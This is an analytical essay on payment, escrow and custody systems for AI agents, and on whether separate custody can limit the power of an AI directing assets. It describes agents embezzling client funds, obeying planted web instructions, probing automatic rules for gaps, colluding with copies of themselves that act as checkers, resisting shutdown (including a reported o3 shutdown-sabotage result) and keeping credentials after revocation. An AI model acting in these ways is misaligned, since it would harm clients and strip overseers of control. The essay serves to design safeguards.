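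The most doubtful assumption is that jobs fail independently. Many agents run on the same few models, so one bad update could make thousands of jobs fail in the same week. An underwriter with 10,000 insured jobs of $100 each, with half the total value covered by collateral, would pay $25,000 if 5 per cent of the jobs failed. If half the jobs failed together, it would owe $250,000. The underwriter would need reserves for a loss that large, and users would pay for them through higher premiums.

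### What TessPay can prove

Goenka and colleagues propose to release escrow automatically when an agent proves that it has done the work. In their system, TessPay, the user first signs mandates for the request, the order and the payment. The money goes into an escrow program on a blockchain. While the agent works, the system collects three main kinds of evidence:

- A record of the agent's exchanges with websites and AI models, in a form that the agent can't alter.
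- A certificate from a protected part of a computer's processor, showing which program ran there.
- A code calculated from the agent's own instructions and tools, showing that nobody swapped them.

Independent validators check the evidence and combine it into a "proof of task execution". The escrow program pays the agent if the proof is valid and refunds the user if it isn't or if time runs out.

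The checks depend on the amount. Below $10, the system may accept a simple receipt and settle many payments together. From $10 to $1,000, it requires a full proof. Above $1,000, it requires several witnesses or extra evidence from the hardware, and may add a waiting period for objections. This seems sensible, but an agent could split a $5,000 job into 600 payments to stay below $10, so the system would need to add up payments to the same agent.

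Suppose a company pays $400 for a report on its competitors. The proof can show that the agent searched a database, sent the results to a particular model and delivered 20 pages. It can't show that the report is right or that the agent looked at the competitors that mattered, which is what the company is paying for. Goenka and colleagues acknowledge that "lazy" or "hallucinated" work might pass, and suggest that later versions could use a model to compare the result with the request. That would help, but the escrow would then depend on the model's judgement, which the agent could try to influence.

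Proofs of this kind work much better for tasks whose result is itself a record, such as paying an electricity bill. They protect less against prompt injection than the paper suggests. Running the agent in protected hardware shows that nobody changed the program, but an unchanged program can still obey an instruction planted on a web page.

The paper is also inconsistent about who controls the user's money. One of its goals is to keep private keys away from agents, and it stores the keys in a separate part of the system. But in its description of a payment, the user's agent fetches the wallet keys from a database before the money goes into escrow. If the agent receives those keys, even briefly, it has full control of the wallet. The system should instead sign the transfer itself after checking the mandate. Goenka and colleagues test the design by reasoning through four attacks, not by running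 it with real payments.

### Registered agents and one shared escrow

ERC-8004, a standard launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026, is meant to help agents judge whether a stranger they might hire is reliable. It provides public registries where agents can list themselves and receive reviews. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and review on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

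| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviews with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

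Most of the 173,473 registrations were placeholders. Reviews were no more reliable, because anyone except an agent's owner or operator could review it without having hired it, and the owner could get around the ban by opening another wallet. A review on Base typically cost about a quarter of a cent. The standard also didn't limit scores, so a single score of about −155,000 would have reduced the most-reviewed agent's average to zero, even though it had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9.

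The researchers flagged reviewers whose wallets got their first money from the same source. This doesn't prove that one person controlled them, since a company can fund many strangers' wallets. But the largest groups also used the same templates to give the same scores to long lists of agents, which looks much more like the work of software than of customers. Even if a third of the flagged reviewers were genuine, an escrow agent or insurer would be unwise to rely on these scores.

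The study also found 669 reviews on Base that included the number of an x402 payment. In 668 of them, the payment had gone to the same address, an escrow contract that all jobs under Virtuals' Agent Commerce Protocol share. The contract holds the client's money while the agent does the work. It pays the agent, minus fees, if the job succeeds, and returns the money to the client if the job fails or expires.

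This contract is a pooled account. A deposit doesn't identify its job, and a separate entry marks the job as funded. An outsider can therefore see the total and the list of jobs, but can't reliably match the money to the jobs. Users of Synapse had a similar problem, but this contract's records should be harder to lose because they are public and the program that holds the money also keeps the list.

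Because clients share one contract, a flaw in it could expose all their money at once. The contract is also of a type that usually lets an administrator replace the underlying code. Anyone with that power could in principle change the refund rule or redirect the money, so clients have reason to ask who has it and whether changes take effect immediately. The 669 reviews are only about 0.5 per cent of those on Base, so they don't show how most agents get paid.

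### Quarantine for what an agent acquires

All these systems control the money an agent sends. Zhu and Wang's September 2026 proposal focuses more on what the agent receives in return. For example, an agent might have permission to spend $20 on a cloud computer that can only read certain files. It pays the right company the right amount, but the computer comes with an administrator's login that can also change files and contact outside systems. The payment passes every check, but the agent now has much more power than its user intended.

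Some resources are free, so an agent limited to one helper could get four by opening four free accounts under different names. Refunds can also leave an agent with both the money and the access if its login still works after it returns a purchase.

Zhu and Wang would put a broker between the agent and anything it acquires. The process has six steps:

1. The agent proposes to acquire something.
2. The broker reserves the money or other resources needed.
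3. The broker sends the order.
4. Whatever comes back goes into quarantine, where the agent can't use it.
5. The broker asks the provider what the resource can actually do.
6. The broker activates it only if it fits the user's limits, counting everything the agent already has.

The last check matters because two resources that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. For example, a user might let an agent read confidential files or publish on the web, but not both. After activation, the agent gets a reference that works only through the broker, never the password or key itself. It also needs a new single-use permit for each protected action. The broker is in effect a custodian of the agent's access, and the agent is only authorized to direct the broker.

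Cloud companies already have some protections of this kind. Amazon, for example, separates permission to start a computer from permission to give that computer a particular role. Zhu and Wang want one set of rules that works across companies and covers accounts, passwords and newly created agents as well as computers.

A prototype accepted all 20 safe cases and rejected all 40 unsafe ones in a test of 60 prepared cases. In a further 18 cases using real software components and local containers (isolated programs on one machine), both safe cases finished and none of the 16 unsafe ones started a container without permission. The full check typically took about two milliseconds of computing time, excluding storage and network delays. These results show that the rules work as written on cases their inventors chose. The tests didn't involve a model looking for ways around the rules, or a real cloud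 company.

The guarantee also depends on three demanding conditions. Every resource has to pass through the broker, so the guarantee fails if a provider emails a password straight to the agent. The broker has to recognise when several accounts belong to the same agent, and the provider has to report accurately what its product can do. Zhu and Wang examined 32 units of public documentation from AP2 and four other sources, and no single unit supplied all the information the broker would need.

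Somebody would therefore have to write and maintain a separate adapter for each provider, which is a lot of work for an agent that only orders office chairs. Adapters for cloud computers, logins and new agents seem worth writing first, because an agent can use those resources to get more. Until an adapter exists, the safe choice is to keep the resource in quarantine and ask a person, though this causes some delay.

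## Whether separate custody limits the power of an AI that directs assets

The payment systems built for AI agents so far mostly limit what an agent can spend or acquire. Some safety researchers would build the limit into the agent by penalising it for gaining power. Critics reply that useful work needs resources; a warehouse, for example, can't be run without stock. Separate custody may answer this objection, because an agent can direct resources that somebody else holds and can withdraw.

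### Penalties for gaining power

In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Alexander Turner asks whether people could build capable agents that have limited effects on the world and don't seek power, even without knowing how to give them the right goals. In his method, attainable utility preservation, the designer picks a varied set of extra goals, and the agent loses points whenever an action changes how well it could pursue them.

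*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives the formula for the penalty. For each extra goal, the formula takes the difference between the best score the agent could reach after the action and the best it could reach after doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of these differences, ignoring their signs. The designer divides it by a scaling figure, such as the total of the do-nothing scores, and multiplies it by a number, λ, that sets how cautious the agent should be.

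Suppose an agent earns 10 points for restocking a warehouse and λ is 20. If it does nothing, it could score 40, 50 and 60 on three extra goals, or 150 in total. Ordering from the usual supplier changes each score by 5, so the agent loses 20 × 15/150, or 2 points, and keeps 8. Moving the company's cash into the agent's own wallet raises each score by 30, so the agent loses 20 × 90/150, or 12 points, and ends with minus 2. It therefore orders from the usual supplier.

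The penalty needs to count increases in the agent's ability to pursue goals as well as decreases. An agent that hides from the people trying to correct it can pursue most goals better than one they have switched off, and *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) points out that a penalty on decreases alone would not discourage it from hiding.

Critics doubt that such an agent could do much. If λ were 100, the penalty for ordering the stock would cancel all 10 points, and the agent would have no reason to order it. A lower λ would let the agent do bigger jobs but also seize more power. Businesses would also be tempted to buy a rival agent without the penalty.

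### Two measures of power

A more exact definition of power helps in judging whether separate custody limits it. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, where a goal is a rule that gives every state of the world a score. For each goal, they calculate the highest total score the agent could achieve from its present state, leaving out the score of that state, which it can't change. They then average these totals over many goals and rescale the result.

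In a simple case, the agent picks one of n end states and stays there, and its goal gives each state an independent random score between 0 and 1. The agent's power is the highest score available to it, averaged over goals, and this equals n/(n + 1). That is 1/2 for one end state, 2/3 for two and 0.999 for 1,024. An agent with no choice still gets 1/2, because an outcome it can't affect may happen to suit it. This measure depends on which goals are included in the average. If the only goal were to be shut down, an agent that had been shut down would have the most power possible.

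Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed in 2005, measures an agent's power without reference to its goals. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the most information that an agent's actions can carry into its future state. It is the number of bits that an observer who sees only the final state would learn, on average, about the agent's actions if the agent chose them to be as informative as possible. When each action has only one possible result, empowerment equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. Chance usually lowers it, because the observer can't always tell whether the final state came from the agent's choices or from luck.

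Ji and colleagues also distinguish the control an agent could exert from the control it actually exerts. A hiker resting on a summit could take any of several paths down, but exerts that control only when walking down one. A custodian has to worry about the control an agent could exert, because a manager who intends to steal may behave just like an honest one for years.

### 1,024 portfolios

A client has $10 million at a bank, divided into ten blocks of $1 million. An AI manager may put each block into a particular share or leave it in cash, but only the client can withdraw anything. Ten yes-or-no choices give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible portfolios. If all are equally available and every order has the intended result, the manager has 10 bits of empowerment.

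Another AI holds the signing keys to ten crypto wallets, each containing $1 million of a client's money. It can leave each wallet alone or move the contents to its own wallet, so it too can bring about 1,024 end states and has 10 bits. On the measure used by Turner and colleagues, both AIs have a power of 0.999.

Now both clients revoke their agents' authority and change the keys to any wallets that are still theirs. The manager's orders no longer have any effect, so it has one possible outcome, or 0 bits. The key holder can still keep or spend the contents of each wallet it has already emptied, so if it emptied three, it has eight possible outcomes, or 3 bits.

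| | Agent at the start | Agent after revocation | Client after revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager, whatever it bought | 10 bits | 0 bits | 10 bits |
| Key holder that took nothing | 10 bits | 0 bits | 10 bits |
| Key holder that took three wallets | 10 bits | 3 bits | 7 bits |
| Key holder that took all ten | 10 bits | 10 bits | 0 bits |

A simple penalty on the agent's power at the start treats the manager and the key holder alike, and penalizes the manager for authority its client wanted it to have. Measuring power after revocation distinguishes the two, because choosing a portfolio adds nothing to the manager's penalty, while each wallet the key holder empties adds one bit to its penalty. The critics' claim that useful work needs resources is true but incomplete, because the manager needs to use the $10 million while it works but doesn't need to be able to keep it.

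A designer could instead leave the ordinary penalty in place and include the client's right to revoke in the agent's model of the future. The result would depend on how likely the agent thought revocation was. An agent that expected to talk its client out of revoking would count almost all its authority as permanent. The penalty does not depend on that estimate if it assumes that revocation happens and counts what the agent can still do afterwards.

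It is better to check the last column of the table too, because a measure of the agent's power alone can miss a loss to the client. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, points out that showing that AI systems will gain power is not enough to show that humans will lose it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) would have AI systems increase human power and share it fairly, and calls it debatable whether a power-seeking robot is a problem if people gain power as well. In the table, the agent's gain is always the client's loss, but a key holder that accidentally destroyed one key would leave the client with 9 bits and gain nothing itself.

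### What the bits leave out

Counting outcomes doesn't measure how much they matter. A manager choosing among 1,024 nearly identical bond funds has 10 bits of choice, while an agent that can only decide whether to wire $10 million to an arms dealer has 1 bit.

In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove that this problem can be arbitrarily bad. An assistant that tries to maximise a person's empowerment may give them control over many things they don't care about, when it could have let them achieve every goal they might have. The researchers compare empowerment with a measure of how likely a person would be to achieve each possible goal if they tried. In simulations of random environments, the measures they studied were correlated but gave the same best state only about half the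 time.

Empowerment is also hard to calculate. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) notes that the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. A fund manager with 1,024 choices a day has about a million possible sequences over two days and about 10³⁰ over ten, which is too many to check.

The calculation can leave out actions the agent isn't allowed to take. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) counts only the action sequences that an agent's budget permits. A client can apply the same idea to a manager's mandate. If the mandate bans two of the ten shares, 256 possible portfolios remain, or 8 bits. For most clients, though, it is more useful to ask directly what the agent could still do an hour after losing its authority. A list of accounts, contracts and passwords, with a dollar figure beside each, would answer most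 of that question.

### Influence without possession

An agent can use other people's money to put pressure on companies without taking any of it. If it directs 8 per cent of a company's shares, it can threaten to sell them unless the company hires a supplier it favours. The custodian would see nothing unusual. The client can end the threat by revoking the agent's authority, but has to find out about it first. It would help more for the client to keep the voting rights and cap the agent's stake in any one company, because these limits apply even if the client never learns of a threat.

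This influence is harder to notice when many clients use the same agent. If 100,000 clients each let one model direct $10 million, the model directs $1 trillion, although each account looks modest. Each client can withdraw only its own money, and no client knows the total. To find it, a regulator would have to add up holdings by model as well as by owner.

Trades an agent has already made also remain in force after the client revokes its authority. Custody does little to stop unfairly priced trades, so an agent might, for example, lend $2 million for ten years to a company run by an accomplice. Strictly, a measure of the agent's power after revocation should include whatever the accomplice would still spend on its behalf, but only someone who knew about the connection could include it. A client can limit the damage by allowing only assets that can be sold within a few days, and by delaying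 any irreversible commitment for a day so that a person can cancel it. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that after published incidents of agents taking unauthorised, irreversible actions, a responsible director could not deploy one without limits on its authority and a way to revoke it.

The agent may also resist being shut down. Turner and colleagues prove that in many environments where people can shut an agent down, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most goals the agent could have. Their theorems cover optimal agents in simplified environments, so they don't establish how a trained model will behave. But in experiments in 2025, Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs.

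Separate custody lets the client revoke the agent's authority at the bank without the agent's cooperation. The agent can still argue against revocation, for instance by warning that a new manager would sell at a loss. A client could guard against this by deciding in advance what would trigger revocation, such as a 15 per cent fall in the value of the assets or an unexplained payment.

### Checks at machine speed

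Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, argues that human approval becomes an impossible bottleneck once millions of agents trade with one another, and that checking a payment of a fraction of a cent costs far more than the payment. An agent that makes a million payments of $0.001 a day spends only $1,000. If each payment took ten seconds to check, the job would need about 350 people working eight-hour days, and in practice they would soon approve everything.

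This argument is strong against human approval of each payment but much weaker against custody. Custodian banks already settle trades without anyone considering whether each trade is wise. A bank could let the agent spend up to $1,000 a day on data from approved sellers, automatically refuse anything else, and have a person review the totals and the exceptions.

A fast agent can also search for gaps in automatic rules. If the bank refuses a payment to an unknown company, the agent can try thousands of small variations until one gets through. The bank should therefore suspend the agent after, say, five refusals in an hour. That would sometimes interrupt an honest agent with a software fault, but a short delay usually does much less harm than a theft.

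Separate custody also protects the client less if the bank checks the agent's instructions with the same model the agent uses. Suppose a thief hides an instruction on a web page that fools the agent once in 100 attempts, and the bank's checker, a different model, wrongly approves one in 100 of the resulting payments. If the two models' mistakes are independent, the thief succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. But if the checker is a copy of the agent's model, whatever fools the agent will probably fool the checker too, so the thief may succeed almost once in 100 attempts.

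Copies of an AI might even cooperate deliberately. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) suggests that an AI may trust exact copies of itself with shared assets because it can infer that they have the same goals. Such trust would be convenient inside one organisation but dangerous between an agent and the custodian meant to check it. Simple software that can't interpret instructions should enforce the fixed limits. If the custodian also wants a model to judge unusual payments, it should use one from a different developer and send the largest payments to a person.

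### What an agent keeps after revocation

Separate custody doesn't extend to an agent's knowledge. An agent that has managed a fund for a year knows which shares the fund plans to sell, and it will still know after its authority is revoked. It may also have copied passwords or its own model weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. In the earlier example, a manager that had secretly kept the login to another account would have more than 0 bits left.

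Some of these risks can be partly reduced. A broker can keep passwords away from the agent and quarantine whatever it acquires, as Zhu and Wang propose. The client can show the agent only the information each task needs. But an agent that can't see a fund's trading plans will manage the fund badly, so someone has to accept part of the risk.

Arbel and colleagues are less worried about copies. They compare stolen model weights in a folder to DNA in a test tube, because weights do nothing until a computer runs them. In the system they propose, a copy without its own registered company would be "unbanked", and sellers of computing power would have good reasons to refuse it. This would seriously hinder a copy that has to pay for its computers, but not one that breaks into other people's. Blycha and colleagues warn that models may soon be able to replicate without access to data centres. If they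 are right, controlling an agent's money will be much less effective at controlling its copies.

Experience with human managers may also not carry over well to AI agents. Most human managers would lose their careers, and perhaps their freedom, if they stole from clients, and fear of prison may explain some of the apparent success of custody among humans. Xu argues that nobody can shame an AI agent, imprison it or fine it in any meaningful way.

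Weaker deterrence makes custody a less complete safeguard, but also a more necessary one. Madoff faced the same deterrents as any other manager, and they didn't protect clients whose money he could spend on his own. The people behind an agent can also still be punished. Blycha and colleagues propose registering every agent as a legal object attached to an identified person or company, which would be responsible for the agent and could cancel its authority. A developer with a reputation to protect will probably test its agents more carefully, even if the agents have no reputations of their own.

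### Letting AIs own assets

Arbel and colleagues propose nearly the opposite of custody. They would let AIs hold assets, so that the threat of losing them would discourage bad behaviour. Their "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run, could own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Whichever AI had the master key could spend the company's assets as it liked and give other AIs tokens with limited permissions, such as buying things for up to $100. A public registry would record the owners and let banks and sellers check each token.

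The argument starts from the claim that any agent with goals needs resources, above all computing power. If an A-corp defrauds a customer, a court can take some of its assets, leaving less for its AIs' goals. AIs that plan ahead will therefore avoid fraud, even if they care nothing about the law or the victim. They will also be careful about sharing the master key, because an AI with other goals could waste the money. Companies that choose badly will run out of assets, and the better-run ones will survive.

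A custodian protects the client from the agent but does little to protect anyone else, because it gives the agent no reason to treat them well. An agent that spreads false rumours to move a share price may make money for its client, and it has nothing of its own to lose. An A-corp could lose everything it owns, which gives it a reason to avoid harming others.

That threat is a stronger deterrent when the company owns more. Suppose a fraud would bring in $2 million, with a 30 per cent chance that a court discovers it and takes the proceeds and everything else the company owns. The expected gain is 70 per cent of $2 million, or $1.4 million. A company with $1 million of other assets has an expected loss of $300,000, so the fraud is profitable on average, but a company with $5 million has an expected loss of $1.5 million, which is more than the expected gain. The threat therefore works best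 on AIs that are already rich, which also have the most power to misuse.

A company close to failure has even less reason to be careful. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) describes running out of resources as a kind of interruption and notes that an agent's incentives may differ from those of the people it serves. For example, an A-corp might have $100,000 and owe $150,000 on Friday. If it staked everything on a 30 per cent chance of doubling its money, it would have only $60,000 on average. But without the bet it will certainly fail, and if it loses the bet, its creditors bear most of the loss. The managers of MF Global faced a similar temptation.

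The two proposals also assume different things about what an AI wants.

| If the agent... | Separate custody | A-corps |
|---|---|---|
| Needs resources for long-term goals | Limits what it can take | Give it a reason to behave |
| Cares only about finishing today's task | Limits what it can take | Have little effect |
| Obeys an instruction planted by a thief | Limits the loss | Have little effect at the time |
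| Plans one large, final betrayal | Limits the money it can use | May give it more money to use |
| Can do harm without money | Has little effect | Give it something to lose |

Custody depends very little on the agent's goals, because a bank can refuse a payment without knowing why the agent asked for it. A-corps need an agent that looks ahead, understands the legal threat and values what it could do later with the assets. Arbel and colleagues stress that the agent only has to recognise that it will fail without resources, not feel fear. This is more convincing than Xu's claim that fines can't matter, at least for an agent with a project lasting months. For an agent that exists for twenty seconds, the incentive would have to come from the AI that created it, which has to protect the company's assets.

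Arbel and colleagues respond to the worry about a final betrayal by arguing that A-corps would lead AIs to acquire resources openly, where courts can see and confiscate them. They add that AIs that could get rich legally would gain less from breaking the law, and that other A-corps that benefit from trade would have an interest in stopping one that turned on humans. These arguments have some force while many companies have similar strength and courts can still enforce their orders, but they are much weaker if thousands of companies run on the same model and share a hidden goal.

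One objection is that AIs could end up owning much of the economy. Proponents of A-corps answer that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, and that the gains from automation might otherwise go to a few technology firms. That may be true, but it depends on people keeping political control while losing economic control. Rich companies already spend heavily to influence governments, and an A-corp would have the same reasons to do so.

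The proposals could overlap. An A-corp would still need a bank, which would check whether each token allowed the payment. The bank could also limit the master key, for example by requiring the human owner's approval for any transfer above $50,000. The company would then have assets to lose but couldn't empty its account alone. It would be somewhat slower and less independent, but much better protected against theft or a planted instruction.

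An A-corp's human owner can also take its assets as dividends and close it, as Arbel and colleagues acknowledge. If an AI expects this, the assets give it little reason to behave. Arbel and colleagues suggest that an owner might let successful AIs spend some of the money on their own goals, as a kind of salary. The AI would then have to trust the owner to keep paying, and the owner would have to accept not knowing exactly what the money was for. For ordinary work such as investing a pension or buying stock, custody seems the better starting point because it requires less trust from both sides.

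### Who should hold the computers and the credentials

An agent also depends on the computers it runs on and the credentials it uses to access other systems. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) distinguishes revoking an agent's mandate, which ends its authority to act for someone, from shutting it down, which ends its operation. Different parties can have these powers. For example, a pension fund might be able to revoke an agent's authority to trade, while only the software company that runs the agent can switch it off.

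Xu would let agents pay for computing power from their own wallets with money they had earned, so that they could keep running without human funding. This is efficient for an agent making millions of tiny payments. But an agent that pays its own bills can keep running after its client has lost interest, and a supplier that gets paid on time has little reason to ask questions. It would be safer for a person to approve the computing budget for a short period. For example, an agent that costs $200 a day to run, with a $1,400 budget that someone must renew every week, would stop within a week if everyone forgot about it.

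It usually makes sense for the software company to run the agent's computers, since few clients have the equipment or staff. But the company shouldn't also hold credentials that can move the client's money, and a custodian shouldn't run the agent, because either arrangement would again put one firm in charge of both directing and holding the assets.

For access to online accounts, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, propose that users could authorise an agent without making it the owner of the account. The authority would cover only things the user could already do, and the user could revoke it at any time. They compare three answers to the question of who should decide whether an agent may enter:

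- If the platform decides, it can keep out dangerous software, but it can also block useful agents to protect its own business. Developers and users then have less reason to invest in them.
- If the user decides, the platform can't do this, but the agent's developer may ignore costs that fall on others, such as leaks of other people's data.
- If certification decides, the platform must admit an agent that meets set standards for security, records and revocation, and may refuse any other.

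Certification did better in the simulations, but these use illustrative numbers and don't estimate the effects in any real dispute. Certification suits custody well because a bank that sells its own investment service has an obvious motive to reject a client's outside agent, and certification would remove its excuse for doing so. Splitting a key between the client and another party could add protection for unusually large transfers.

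When several parties hold these powers, the order in which they are revoked matters. If the software company switches off the computers while the credentials still work, a copy of the agent running elsewhere can keep using them. The client should cancel the agent's authority at the bank first, then its credentials, and then its computing budget. Someone also has to take over unfinished trades, so the bank should keep its own record of every instruction rather than rely on the agent to explain what it was doing.
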